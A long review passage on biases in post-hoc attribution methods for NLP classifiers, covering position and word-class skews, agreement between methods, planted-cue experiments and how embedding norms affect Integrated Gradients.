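Kamp and colleagues arranged the texts this way for a second experiment, with the same two models and six methods. They fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT to recognise texts that describe causes and effects, using annotated sentences about climate change, Russian politics and traffic congestion. Each input has three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal. They drew 900 triples for training and 100 for testing and used each triple in all six orders, which gave 5,400 training inputs and 600 test inputs. The classifiers learned this task almost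 perfectly, with F1 scores above 0.98.

The six orders provide a reference distribution for sentence positions. Suppose one sentence in a triple has the strongest causal signal, perhaps the word "because". Across the six orders, that sentence comes first, middle and last twice each, so a method that follows the signal will place a third of its top scores in each position. A longer sentence has more tokens that could get the top score, but this doesn't change the distribution because the sentence appears equally often in each position.

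As with the random labels, this design controls the text but not the model, so a skew could still come from either the method or the model. All three sentences point to the same class, so the classifier could probably predict that class without any one of them, and even a slight bias in the model may determine which token ranks highest.

On BERT, the top tokens fell somewhat more often in the last sentence, especially for non-causal texts. This matches BERT's bias towards the end of the random strings. ModernBERT showed less position bias overall. Its Bias-agg, the distance from an even split also used for the random strings, was only 0.01 to 0.03 on non-causal texts. The methods differed more on causal texts, where Bias-agg was 0.11 for Partition SHAP and 0.01 for LIME.

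With three positions, a distance of 0.11 results if about 46% of the top scores fall in one sentence and the other two share the rest equally. A distance of 0.03 corresponds to about 37% in one sentence. LIME's distance of 0.01 is roughly what chance would produce with 300 causal test texts and ten runs. The largest possible distance for three positions is only 0.68, so these values are not directly comparable with those for the random strings. Partition SHAP and LIME both remove tokens, and both explained the same classifiers on the same texts, so a preference of ModernBERT for one sentence position can't by itself explain why only Partition SHAP shows a skew.

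The runs with different seeds gave similar distributions over the three positions, with average distances between 0.03 and 0.15. Kamp and colleagues take this to suggest that the methods consistently find the dominant signal. I doubt the measure can show this, because ten runs that picked a sentence at random from each text would also have nearly identical distributions, with about a third of the top scores in each position. Establishing consistency would require checking whether the runs pick the same sentence in the same text.

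For BERT, LIME mostly selected causal verbs such as "produce", "increases" and "weaken". For ModernBERT, IntGrad (the average gradient without the final multiplication) selected some causal verbs, but also punctuation, determiners and topic words such as "climate", "regime" and "emissions". Kamp and colleagues call these ModernBERT explanations implausible. They are implausible as evidence of causality, but the classifier may have learned something else. In the printed causal example, two sentences are about the climate and one is about travel times, while all three sentences of the non-causal example are about Russian politics. If the rest of the data is like this, a classifier could do well by recognising the topic, and a high score for "climate" would be correct.

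Non-causal texts are harder for all the methods, because no particular word marks a sentence as non-causal. Kamp and colleagues found more function words and punctuation among the top tokens in these texts. This may be because the classifier treats "non-causal" as the default and changes its output only when the text contains a causal expression. The scores in a non-causal text might then all be small and close together, and common tokens would often rank first because there are many of them.

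### How much punctuation is too much?

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, counted word classes in a different task, natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on about 549,000 sentence pairs with ten random seeds. They analysed only the model whose attributions varied least, which had an F1 score of 0.89. The six attribution methods were again those of the ferret library. For each of 9,842 test pairs, they took the four highest-scored tokens, because human annotators had marked four words on average.

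The methods fell into two groups. Punctuation filled roughly 10% of the top-four places for IntGrad, gradient × input and standard IG (which the researchers label "Integrated Gradient × Input"). This was not the case for Partition SHAP, LIME and the vanilla gradient, whose results were closer to the human annotators' choices. The researchers tested 36 differences between the groups, covering stop words (a list of very common, mostly grammatical words), punctuation and parts of speech. Of these, 25 were statistically significant. No difference within a group was significant. Six of the 11 non-significant differences between the groups involved standard IG, so it belongs somewhere between the two.

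Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens argue that the preference for punctuation comes from the attribution methods. Nearly every test pair consists of two sentences that each end in a full stop, so a full stop can hardly reveal the class. They suggest that some methods find the approximate position of a signal but not the exact token, and give the full stop a high score because it is nearby.

However, the 10% may only reflect how common punctuation is in the text. The average pair has 24.4 tokens, and two full stops make up 8% of them. With a few commas as well, picking four tokens at random would select punctuation about as often as these methods did. The other three methods are more clearly skewed, since they select punctuation less often than its share of the text would predict. That skew may well be right if punctuation matters little to the model.

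IntGrad may be selecting words almost blindly. If DistilBERT normalises its embeddings as BERT does, IntGrad's scores should again cancel to little more than rounding errors. This would not explain the results for gradient × input, whose scores do not cancel in this way.

Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2020) had earlier found similar numbers in question answering. In *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA*, they trained BERT on two datasets, SQuAD and DuoRC, to find the answer to a question in a passage. They applied IG separately at each of BERT's twelve layers, treating the vectors that enter a layer as the input, and counted how many of the five highest-scored words belonged to each word class. Only the first layer's results are attributions to the input itself, since the vectors at later layers already contain information from other words.

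At the first layer, nouns and numbers made up 50% of the five words ranked highest by integrated gradients (IG) on SQuAD and 56% on DuoRC. Verbs made up 13% on both datasets, stop words 13% and 10%, and punctuation 11% on both. These shares stayed broadly similar through the later layers. Ramnath and colleagues were surprised that stop words and punctuation scored about as well as verbs and adjectives, but they do not report how common each class is in the passages. Stop words must make up far more than an eighth of ordinary English prose, so IG probably selected them less often than chance would. The task also provides an obvious explanation for the lead of nouns and numbers, since between a quarter and a third of the top words on SQuAD were part of the predicted answer, and about 82% of the words in SQuAD answers are nouns or numbers.

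The choice of the top five words also matters, because Ramnath and colleagues found that the remaining words had almost even scores once they removed the top two. The third, fourth and fifth places may therefore have gone to words that scored barely higher than the rest of the passage. Punctuation's 10% share could come largely from these near-ties, even if no comma scored high.

High scores can also mislead on questions that ask "how many". About 6% of the numbers in SQuAD passages were among the five highest-scoring words in BERT's first layer, and about 16% in its last. Most of these numbers were not the answer, yet BERT answered 87% of the questions exactly right. Ramnath and colleagues present this as a puzzle. Part of the explanation may be that they scored each word by the length of its attribution vector, which is never negative, so the score can't distinguish a number the model ruled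 out from one that supported the answer.

### Comparing the selected words with the whole text

In *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, Lai, Cai and Tan (2019) compared the words that each method scored highest with all the words in the test set. The three tasks were to classify Yelp reviews and sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and hotel reviews as genuine or fake. For each task they trained two versions of a support vector machine (a linear classifier that adds up one weight per word), XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees), a recurrent neural network with attention, and BERT. They compared each model's built-in scores, such as the weights of the linear classifier or the attention of BERT, with the scores from LIME and SHAP. They analysed up to the ten highest-scored words per text, or up to five for the short film-review sentences.

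Determiners such as "the" made up a smaller share of the important words than of the texts, according to the built-in scores, the only ones broken down by word class. The words selected by LIME and SHAP generally had a mix of word classes closer to that of the texts than the built-in scores did, with some exceptions for the two neural networks. A close match doesn't show that a selection is unbiased, since random selection would match the texts perfectly. If a model relies on adjectives, a good method should select a much higher proportion of adjectives than the text contains. The distance from the texts' mix of word classes therefore can't be used to rank methods.

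The linear classifier can be examined more closely because its weights are known. Lai and colleagues list the ten most important words in a restaurant review. The list based on the weights has mostly content words, including "sauce", "seating", "park", "prepared", "fresh" and "favorite". LIME's list for the same classifier also contains "fresh" and "favorite", but it includes "the", "and", "be" and "you" as well. This looks like a clear case of method bias towards function words.

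"The" could have contributed more to this prediction than a rarer word with a larger weight, as LIME's explanation indicates. "The" occurs four times in the review and "and" three times, and LIME deletes all occurrences of a word together. If the classifier counts words, deleting "the" removes four times its weight. This is the difference between local and global attribution that Ancona and colleagues illustrated with the two investments. But the argument does not apply to "be" and "you", which occur only once each. Their scores may be partly due to the researchers' set-up. The linear classifier returned a class but no probability, so the researchers gave LIME 0.999 or 0.001 for each altered text. LIME could then detect the effect of a deletion only if it helped to flip the class, and with 1,000 altered texts per explanation, some words could have received high scores by chance.

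Methods also disagreed more on the neural networks than on the simpler models. For BERT, the words that SHAP selected sometimes overlapped with those of other methods little more than random words would have. The study used a gradient-based version of SHAP for neural networks, so this result is weak evidence about Partition SHAP.

### Different tokens, same phrase

Two attribution methods can highlight the same phrase but choose different words in it, such as "the" and "dog" in "the dog". Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens looked for this pattern among noun phrases that the vanilla gradient, gradient × input, Partition SHAP and LIME had all highlighted in some way. The vanilla gradient selected the noun in 99% of the 1,963 phrases that consisted of a determiner and a noun. Gradient × input selected the determiner in nearly half of those cases.

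This is good evidence that the two methods differ in lexical preference on the same model. It doesn't show how often methods agree on a phrase, because the researchers included only phrases on which all four agreed. They therefore also measured agreement over all the test pairs. For each pair of methods, they scored every token that at least one method selected, giving it 1 if both selected it and 0.5 if only one did, and then averaged the scores. If two methods select four tokens each and share two, six tokens are scored, and the agreement is (2 × 1 + 4 × 0.5)/6 = 0.67. If they share none, it is 0.5.

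For this comparison, a token was selected if its score was above the average for the text and higher than those of both neighbours, so the number of selected tokens varied. Average agreement was 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for phrases, compared with 0.54 and 0.57 for random selection. Agreement on phrases therefore appeared to exceed chance by more (0.12 against 0.07).

However, the researchers calculated those chance levels for four tokens per text, and the variable rule often selected more. It selected an average of 7.3 tokens for IntGrad and 6.8 for gradient × input. Selecting more tokens makes agreement by chance more likely. In a later test of the same rule, the researchers shuffled each method's scores within the text and measured how well the method agreed with its shuffled version. The table gives these chance levels and the range of each method's agreement with the other methods.

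| Method | Tokens: shuffled | Phrases: shuffled | Tokens: other methods | Phrases: other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.56 to 0.78 | 0.64 to 0.82 |
| LIME | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.57 to 0.78 | 0.65 to 0.82 |
| Vanilla gradient | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.58 to 0.68 | 0.66 to 0.73 |
| Gradient × input | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.56 to 0.60 | 0.64 to 0.69 |
| IntGrad | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.58 to 0.59 | 0.66 to 0.68 |
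| IntGrad × I (standard IG) | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.58 to 0.64 | 0.66 to 0.70 |

The shuffled scores average 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for phrases. The methods exceed this chance level by about 0.03 on both, so the advantage of phrases disappears. Some pairs of methods agree well, and Partition SHAP and LIME agree most, at 0.78 on tokens and 0.82 on phrases. IntGrad agrees with every other method less than with its own shuffled scores, as expected if its scores were mostly rounding errors.

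Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens speculate that gradient × input and IntGrad are among the less faithful methods, since they agree so little with the others. They also note that some methods may agree because they are built similarly. This could apply to Partition SHAP and LIME, which both delete tokens.

### Do frequent words attract high scores?

There is very little direct evidence on whether attribution scores depend on how common a word is. The relevant measure is a word's average score per occurrence, which few researchers have plotted against frequency. Counts of top-scoring tokens can't answer the question, because a common word has more chances to score highest.

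For *Modeling Subjective Assessments of Guilt in Newspaper Crime Narratives*, Kreiss, Wang and Potts (2020) asked people to read 1,821 short crime stories, rate how likely the suspect was to be guilty, and highlight the passages behind their rating. They trained BERT models to predict the ratings and applied integrated gradients (IG) to the test stories, averaging over 20 models with different splits of the data. Average word scores varied most among rare words, some of which raised the predicted guilt a good deal while others lowered it. Common words had average scores closer to zero.

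This result does not fit a simple preference for frequent words, but it isn't evidence of a preference for rare ones. An average over few occurrences varies more than an average over many. Even if all scores came from the same distribution, the average for a word with 4 occurrences would have ten times the standard deviation of the average for a word with 400. To separate this effect from a real one, researchers would have to compare the spread of individual scores or use equal numbers of occurrences of rare and common words.

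The human highlights in the same study show how misleading raw counts can be. The number of times people highlighted a word correlated with its frequency at *r* = 0.97, but this does not mean that readers judged guilt by word frequency. Kreiss and colleagues therefore looked at the proportion of a word's occurrences that people highlighted, and words such as "allegedly" then stood out. The absolute IG scores hardly correlated with this proportion (*r* = 0.07). This result concerns plausibility, since the models may not have relied on the same words as the readers.

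Another measurement is evidence against a preference for frequent words. *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection* (2024) recorded the gradient for each token during training and found that the total size of the gradient was smaller for more frequent tokens. The paper interprets these gradients as a measure of how much the model learns from a token. A model may learn little from the thousandth occurrence of "the" and still rely on it, so the result may not carry over to attributions for a finished model.

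A model's output can also depend on word frequency. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) tested ten reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training, on single-token answers to a question about the best thing. All ten gave higher scores to words that are more frequent in English. This could be because positive words tend to be more common, and only two models still showed the effect once the researchers controlled for sentiment. When the question asked for the worst thing, seven models showed the effect before this control and eight after it. At least some of these models seem to favour common words as such, and a faithful attribution would have to reflect that.

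None of these studies varies a word's frequency while keeping its meaning and grammatical role fixed. Even so, *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025) already corrects for frequency by dividing each IG score by the word's frequency in English. This correction could remove a bias or create one, depending on how word frequency and IG scores are related, which nobody has properly measured.

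### Two methods on the same transcripts

In applied work, disagreement between methods can change the conclusions an explanation seems to support about people. *Behind the [MASK]* (Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde, 2026) studtwo a BERT model that detects dementia from speech transcripts. The test set has 48 transcripts of people describing a drawing called "Cookie Theft". The model receives each transcript inside a fixed sentence about the patient's diagnosis and fills in a missing word. It was right in 83% of cases.

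They applied IG to models from five random seeds and averaged the scores for each word that was frequent enough. On average, "reach", "out", "something", "anything" and "cookies" pushed the prediction most towards dementia, and "okay", "lid" and "guess" pushed it most away from it. The filler "uh" also counted against dementia, although other researchers have associated fillers with cognitive impairment. Much of the list is what one says when describing this drawing. The scores for some words also varied widely between seeds. For "cookies", the mean was 0.11 and the standard deviation was 0.19, so the word may well have counted against dementia in some models.

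Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde then ran Partition SHAP on all 48 transcripts for one seed. It highlighted similar kinds of words, including drawing vocabulary and conversational words like "well" and "oh". But of the 20 words at the two ends of the IG list, only 11 had the same direction under both methods. Coin tosses would produce 11 or more matches about 40% of the time. The rank correlation was 0.362. If the two rankings of these 20 words were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur roughly 12% of the time.

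The directions of these 20 words might have been expected to be the easiest to reproduce, because the words had the most extreme IG scores. A clinician who read the two lists would get different answers about which words suggest dementia. However, the lists differ in the number of seeds as well as the method, since the IG scores are averages over five seeds and the SHAP scores come from one. Comparing the methods seed by seed would show how much of the disagreement is due to the methods.

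Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde also tested whether the IG scores were faithful. Masking the 5% of tokens with the highest scores for dementia lowered its predicted probability by only 0.008, and masking the top half raised it by 0.03. Restoring the top half should have raised the probability, but lowered it by 0.09. On an ordinary BERT classifier trained with the same data, restoring the top half raised the probability by 0.12, so the same method can pass this test on one model and fail it on another. Masking half the words of a transcript produces very unnatural text, as they point out, so the results for small fractions deserve more trust. They did not repeat the test for Partition SHAP, whose scores may be no more faithful.

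### When a high score for punctuation is correct

Some classifiers do depend on punctuation. *Token Prediction as Implicit Classification to Identify LLM-Generated Text* (2023) describes a detector of machine-written text that performed worse when the researchers removed the punctuation. They concluded that the detector was not relying on punctuation alone, because integrated gradients (IG) also gave substantial scores to clauses and repeated verbs. They think removing the punctuation disrupts the structure of the text, which the detector had learned to use.

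Under either interpretation, the punctuation affected the output, so a faithful method should assign it some attribution. However, the deletion result doesn't show how large any particular comma's score should be.

The argument about full stops in natural language inference has a gap. Nearly every sentence ends with a full stop, so its presence doesn't help distinguish the classes, but the model may still use it, for example to find where a sentence ends. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens could have checked this by removing the full stops and measuring the change in the output. A negligible change would have supported their view that any excess of punctuation among the top tokens comes from the method, while a large one would have made the high scores look reasonable.

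Counting word classes on natural text doesn't show whether the model relied on the selected words. The deletion check gives only part of the answer, since a model may react to how strange a text looks without full stops. Planting a cue in the training data gives stronger evidence, because researchers then know at least one token that the trained model relies on.

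## Experiments with a planted cue

To plant a cue, researchers change the training data so that one known token decides the label and the rest of the text doesn't help predict it. They train a model on this data and measure its accuracy on new texts. If the accuracy is much higher than it could be without the cue, the model must be using the cue, and a faithful attribution should give it a high score. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of attribution methods, this provides a controlled ground truth about what the model relies on, which human annotations alone cannot provide.

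### Labels that depend only on "the" and "a"

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) planted a cue in function words. They randomly labeled 12,000 beer reviews positive or negative, which removed any connection between the label and the reviewer's opinion. They then changed every article to "the" in the reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The trained classifier got more than 97% of the 1,000 test reviews right. A classifier that ignored the articles would have an expected accuracy of 50% and practically no chance of doing as well.

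This classifier was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, that read each review in both directions. An attention layer then took a weighted average of the vectors at all the words. If attention weights were good attributions, nearly all the weight should have gone to the articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the weight. Over 11 training runs, their share of the weight averaged 10.3%.

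"The" was therefore a true cause of the output, but it scored barely higher than an average word. The likely reason, as DeYoung and colleagues suspected, is that the vector at "beer" in "the beer" already contains information about the article. A low score for a function word can be as wrong as a high one, although it looks much less suspicious on a heat map.

In a second experiment, the articles in one half of each review depended on the label, while those in the other half were randomly set to all "the" or all "a". Each group of articles made up about 4% of the words. When the first half was informative, its articles received 15.9% of the attention on average and those in the second half received 5.9%. When the second half was informative, its articles received 12.0% and those in the first half about 12.6%. These results could reflect a preference for the start of the text, but the runs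 varied too much to tell (the 15.9% has a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points).

A clearer preference for the start of the text appeared in one of their rationale models, which select some of the words and then classify the text from those words alone. Most of these models selected the articles almost perfectly. One model, limited to selecting about 7% of the words, consistently selected the first few words of each review, including some articles, and was still more than 97% accurate. This skew comes from the model's own selection step, not from an attribution method applied afterwards. It would still mislead a reader, because only the articles among the selected words carried information about the label.

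Zhou and colleagues tested gradients, LIME and SHAP only on photographs, where they planted artefacts such as watermarks. None consistently assigned most of its score to the altered region. A gradient-based version of SHAP did best, assigning an average of 69% of its score to regions that covered 40% of the image. These results are weak evidence about text, where the inputs are discrete tokens and the models are different.

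More recently, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, also describe simple averages of attention weights as unreliable. They instead use the measured effects of removing tokens to learn how much weight to give each attention head (one of several attention units that run in parallel in a layer). They report that this works about as well as methods that remove tokens many times for every explanation.

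### Three kinds of cue

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested gradient methods and LIME on text in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* They added invented tokens, here called A, B and C, to the model's vocabulary and used them to build three kinds of cue:

- Single token: A means class 0 and B means class 1.
- Token in context: A and B have these meanings only if C is also in the text.
- Ordered pair: A before B means class 0, and B before A means class 1.

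They planted these cues in film-review sentences of about 20 tokens (SST2), full film reviews about ten times as long (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not (Toxicity). For each dataset, they copied some texts, inserted a cue at random places in the copies and set the label to match the cue. The copies made the dataset 20% larger. For the two-token cues, they also put one of the tokens by itself into some ordinary texts and left the labels unchanged, so that the model could not predict the label from a single token.

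They trained BERT and an LSTM on this mixture. On test texts that all contained a cue, both models were right more than 99.6% of the time in every setting, while models trained on the original data were right 50% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average. The models had therefore learned the cue and could still do the original task.

The main measure was precision, the share of the cue that a method placed at the top of its ranking. With *k* cue tokens per text and *D* the set of test texts,

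$$p@k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{|\,\mathrm{top}_k(x)\cap \mathrm{cue}(x)\,|}{k}$$

For a two-token cue, a method that finds exactly one of the tokens in every text scores 0.5. The table averages the published precision over the three datasets. Here the vanilla gradient is the length of the gradient vector, IG uses a placeholder token as its baseline, and LIME uses 3,000 altered copies of each text.

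| Method | BERT: single token | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: single token | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

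Random scores reached at most 0.10 in any setting on the LSTM, and every method did better than that. But the best method on BERT was the worst on the LSTM, and success with a single token did not guarantee success with two. Each result comes from a single training run, which is a weakness because the skews varied considerably between seeds in the experiments with random labels.

The vanilla gradient's success on BERT is compatible with those experiments, where it usually had the strongest position bias. A planted cue has a very large effect on the output and could easily outweigh a bias that appears when no token matters much. Still, gradients are not trustworthy on every model. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) showed in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* that a model's gradients can point to irrelevant stop words while its predictions stay nearly the same.

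Gradient × input seems to have failed on BERT mainly because it got the sign wrong. On SST2, it ranked the single-token cue first in 29% of texts, yet the cue's mean rank was 17. The cue must therefore have averaged a rank of about 23 or 24 in the other 71%, at or near the bottom of sentences this short. This means the method gave the cue an extreme score, but often one that counted against the class the cue had produced. Ranking tokens by absolute score would probably have found the cue far more often.

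### What changes the result of Integrated Gradients

IG's precision on BERT depended heavily on the baseline, because IG scores each token by its contrast with the baseline. With the all-zero baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, IG's precision matched that of gradient × input to two decimals in all nine settings. For the single-token cue on SST2, it was 0.29 with zeros, 0.71 with the placeholder that BERT's training uses for hidden words and 0.79 with the padding token that fills up short inputs. On IMDB, which also consists of film reviews, the same baselines gave 0.59, 0.99 and 0.28, making the padding token the worst choice instead of the best.

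Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 had little effect. On BERT, the exceptions were two token-in-context settings that used probabilities as the model's output, where precision rose from 0.37 to 0.48 and from 0.34 to 0.47.

IG can also explain the logit, the raw score *f* that the model computes before the function σ turns it into a probability. The derivatives of the two are related by

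$$\frac{\partial \sigma(f)}{\partial x_i} = \sigma(f)\,\big(1-\sigma(f)\big)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Switching from logits to probabilities multiplies the gradient by σ(*f*)(1 − σ(*f*)). At any single point, this factor is the same for all tokens, so the switch can't change the ranking by the vanilla gradient or gradient × input. Along IG's path, however, the factor varies and is largest where the predicted probability is closest to 0.5, so using probabilities gives those parts of the path more weight. For the single-token cue in the Toxicity data, IG's precision on BERT was 0.70 with logits and 0.28 with probabilities.

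The equation also helps to explain the results for another variant of the gradient, which averages a token's derivatives instead of taking the length of the vector. On BERT, its precision for a single-token cue was about 0.41 on all three datasets. As with IntGrad, layer normalisation should make this average zero for every token, apart from rounding errors. The results support this, because precision differed slightly between logits and probabilities (for example, 0.38 and 0.34 for the token in context on IMDB), which should not happen if the scores are more than rounding errors.

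Rounding errors could still produce a precision as high as 0.41, because they tend to be larger where the derivatives are larger. A decisive cue could therefore get the largest error, with a more or less random sign, and rank at the very top or very bottom. The cue's mean rank of 12 on SST2 fits this pattern. Such a method can therefore seem to find strong cues even when its scores on ordinary texts mean very little.

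### What the ordered pair reveals about position

In the ordered-pair data, A and B occur together in both classes, and only their order predicts the label. A model must use position to succeed, so depending on position is correct here. On BERT, the vanilla gradient found both tokens in nearly every text. But it gives each token a single score, which cannot show that order matters. Its heat map highlights the same two tokens in either order, so a reader could easily conclude that their presence mattered and not their order.

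On the LSTM, the vanilla gradient's precision was close to 0.5, as it would be if the method found only one token of each pair. Bastings and colleagues note that the first token "gives away" the label, so the model may really have been more sensitive to one token than the other. Their averages don't show which token the method usually missed. Counting the misses for each would have directly tested for position bias.

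Because the cues were at random positions, a method that always chose the first token would have had a precision close to zero. High precision therefore rules out a position bias strong enough to outweigh a decisive cue. A weaker bias could still exist, and detecting it would require comparing the scores of cues near the start, middle and end of the text.

### Do the rankings hold in later tests?

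In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used gendered words as the cue. They wrote each of 1,610 sentences in female, male and non-binary versions and trained BERT to tell the versions apart. For example, "She touches the heart of her Aunt" became "He touches the heart of his Uncle". In a harder dataset, they changed only the words that referred to the subject, so "Aunt" stayed the same. Many of the cue words are pronouns, so this is a test on function words.

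The researchers measured mass accuracy, the share of the total score that falls on the gendered words. IG did best on every version of BERT, and LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP also did well. This contradicts the ranking from Bastings and colleagues, in which the vanilla gradient was clearly ahead on BERT. Most methods stayed below 0.25 on the harder dataset, so more than three quarters of their score went to words that the researchers had not marked as cues. Some of that may be justified, because the model has to identify the subject before it can use the right pronoun.

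The two rankings may differ because the studies measured success differently. Suppose a method gives the cue in a twenty-word sentence a score of 0.20 and each of the other words about 0.042. Its precision is perfect, but its mass accuracy is only 0.20. The vanilla gradient is especially likely to have low mass accuracy despite high precision, because it scores each word by the length of a vector, which is never negative and hardly ever zero, so every word gets some share. One would have to compute both measures on the same models to find out how much of the disagreement this explains.

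One earlier pattern did recur. Bastings and colleagues had found gradient × input strong on the LSTM and weak on BERT. Wilming and colleagues found it was the best method on a small attention model they trained from scratch, but not on BERT.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names in film reviews and trained GPT-2, a decoder-only model, to classify them. One name appeared only in negative reviews and another only in positive ones. With names planted in just 0.3% of the training reviews, inserting the "negative" actor into positive test reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%. An actor's name is a more realistic cue than an invented token that always determines the label, but the model may not have relied on the name in every review.

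They then compared the score of the planted name with that of a neutral name in the same review. This comparison is well suited to detecting bias because a method can't do better by giving high scores to all names or to a certain place in the text. LIME separated the planted names from the neutral ones better than IG did. The researchers' own method, which finds the attention heads that push most strongly towards a label and traces their output back to tokens, did about as well as LIME on one measure and better on another. They did not test the vanilla gradient, so its success on BERT has not been confirmed on GPT-2.

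The head-based method also has a position effect. In the rating "4/10", it gives "10" a higher score than "4", because GPT-2 can only interpret the rating once it has processed both numbers. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that a final full stop could get a high score for the same reason, if its vector has accumulated information from the whole sentence.

*XAI-Units* (2025) tested five methods on two versions of a language model fine-tuned on texts with trigger words. Feature ablation, which removes parts of the input and measures the change in the output, scored a perfect 1.000 on the deterministic version but 0.078 on the other. A method that works well on one model may therefore work poorly on another, even with the same dataset.

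The later tests therefore support LIME as a way to find a strong cue, but they do not settle whether the vanilla gradient or IG is better on transformers. Most of these models are old, so the 2021 precision figures are not reliable estimates for current models.

### The scores of the other tokens

Planted cues are much simpler than most of what a classifier learns from natural text. When a review is sarcastic, or praises the actors but condemns the plot, no small set of tokens is the correct attribution. Bastings and colleagues chose cues of a few tokens partly because a heat map can display them. A method that finds such cues may still do badly when the evidence is spread over a whole paragraph.

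Finding the cue also doesn't show that the remaining scores are unbiased. Suppose a method always ranks the planted token first and the nearest comma second. With a single-token cue, its precision is 1.00, even though the token it ranks second is wrong in every text. On an ordinary review without a dominant cue, the same method might well rank the comma first. Mass accuracy would reflect the comma's score, but it combines all errors into one number, so it doesn't show whether they fall on commas, on articles or at the end of the text.

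The invented tokens are also less suitable for studying lexical bias because they don't occur in ordinary text. The model learns their embeddings entirely from the planted examples, whereas a word like "the" already has an embedding from earlier training. The reviews from Zhou and colleagues, in which only half of the articles matter, would be a better test. Applying the vanilla gradient, IG, LIME and Partition SHAP to a BERT model trained on these reviews would show whether each method can distinguish a "the" that decides the label from one that does not.

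## Why gradient methods can favour certain words and positions

Integrated Gradients (IG) multiplies two quantities for each token. One is the average gradient along the path, which depends on how sensitive the output is to changes in the token's embedding. The other is the token's displacement from the baseline, which depends on where training happened to put that embedding. With $x_i$ for the embedding of token $i$, $x'_i$ for the baseline vector in the same place and $\bar g_i$ for the average gradient, the token's score is

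$$s_i = (x_i - x'_i)\cdot \bar g_i = \|x_i - x'_i\|\,\|\bar g_i\|\cos\theta_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between the displacement and the average gradient. If two tokens have equally large average gradients at the same angle, and one lies twice as far from the baseline, it scores twice as much. Gradient × input has the same form, with a baseline of zero and the gradient at the input itself. The vanilla gradient has no displacement term.

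In a linear model, displacement times gradient is exactly what a token adds to the output compared with the baseline, so displacement is not a fault in itself. It biases the attribution if distance from the baseline varies with word type or position for reasons that have little to do with the output.

### Do unimportant words have short embeddings?

Sundararajan and colleagues prefer an all-zero baseline because they claim that "unimportant words tend to have small norms", where a vector's norm is its length. If so, the displacement term is useful, since an unimportant word lies close to zero and gets a low score. But they report no measurements of norms, and their two text models were a convolutional question classifier and an LSTM translation system, not transformers.

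Later studies have measured how norms relate to word frequency, but frequency is a poor substitute for importance. The word "not", for example, is very common but important for classifying film reviews.

In BERT, more frequent words seem to have embeddings with smaller norms, as the argument for a zero baseline requires. *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024) cites Liang and colleagues (2021), who found a negative correlation between word frequency and the norms of BERT embeddings. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, state that frequent tokens have much smaller norms than rare ones, based partly on the same work. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) found a rank correlation of −0.63 between a token's count in a web corpus and the variance of the numbers in its embedding.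 If those numbers average about zero, a lower variance means a shorter vector. In a model where frequent tokens have shorter vectors, a zero baseline would tend to lower the scores of "the" and of commas, while people usually complain of the opposite bias.

Newer language models do not follow this pattern. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compares embedding norms with token frequencies in four open models. In Qwen3.8-27B, the median norm rises from 0.78 for the rarest tokens to 1.11 for tokens that occur about once in every 5,600, then falls to 1.05 for the most common. Qwen3.5-9B has the same vocabulary, but its median norm peaks at a lower token frequency, reaching 0.96 before falling to 0.79. In MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, the median rises throughout, from 1.57 to 1.75. The training data of these models is not public, so the frequencies are estimates from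 540 MB of public text and an assumed mixture of languages and genres.

In Qwen3.8-27B, the single-byte ASCII tokens, which include digits and most punctuation, have a median embedding norm of 1.00, compared with 0.93 for ordinary tokens, so punctuation marks do not have especially short embeddings in this model either. The shortest vectors, with norms of about 0.23, mostly belong to spare vocabulary rows that no text ever used, so an embedding close to zero indicates a lack of training rather than low importance.

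The relation also depends on whether a model uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to predict them. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of OLMo-1B after 10,000 training steps. With separate matrices, the input embeddings had hardly changed from their initial values, and their norms clustered between 0.8 and 1.0. With a shared matrix, norms rose with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then fell. These are early checkpoints, so the separate input embeddings may have spread out later.

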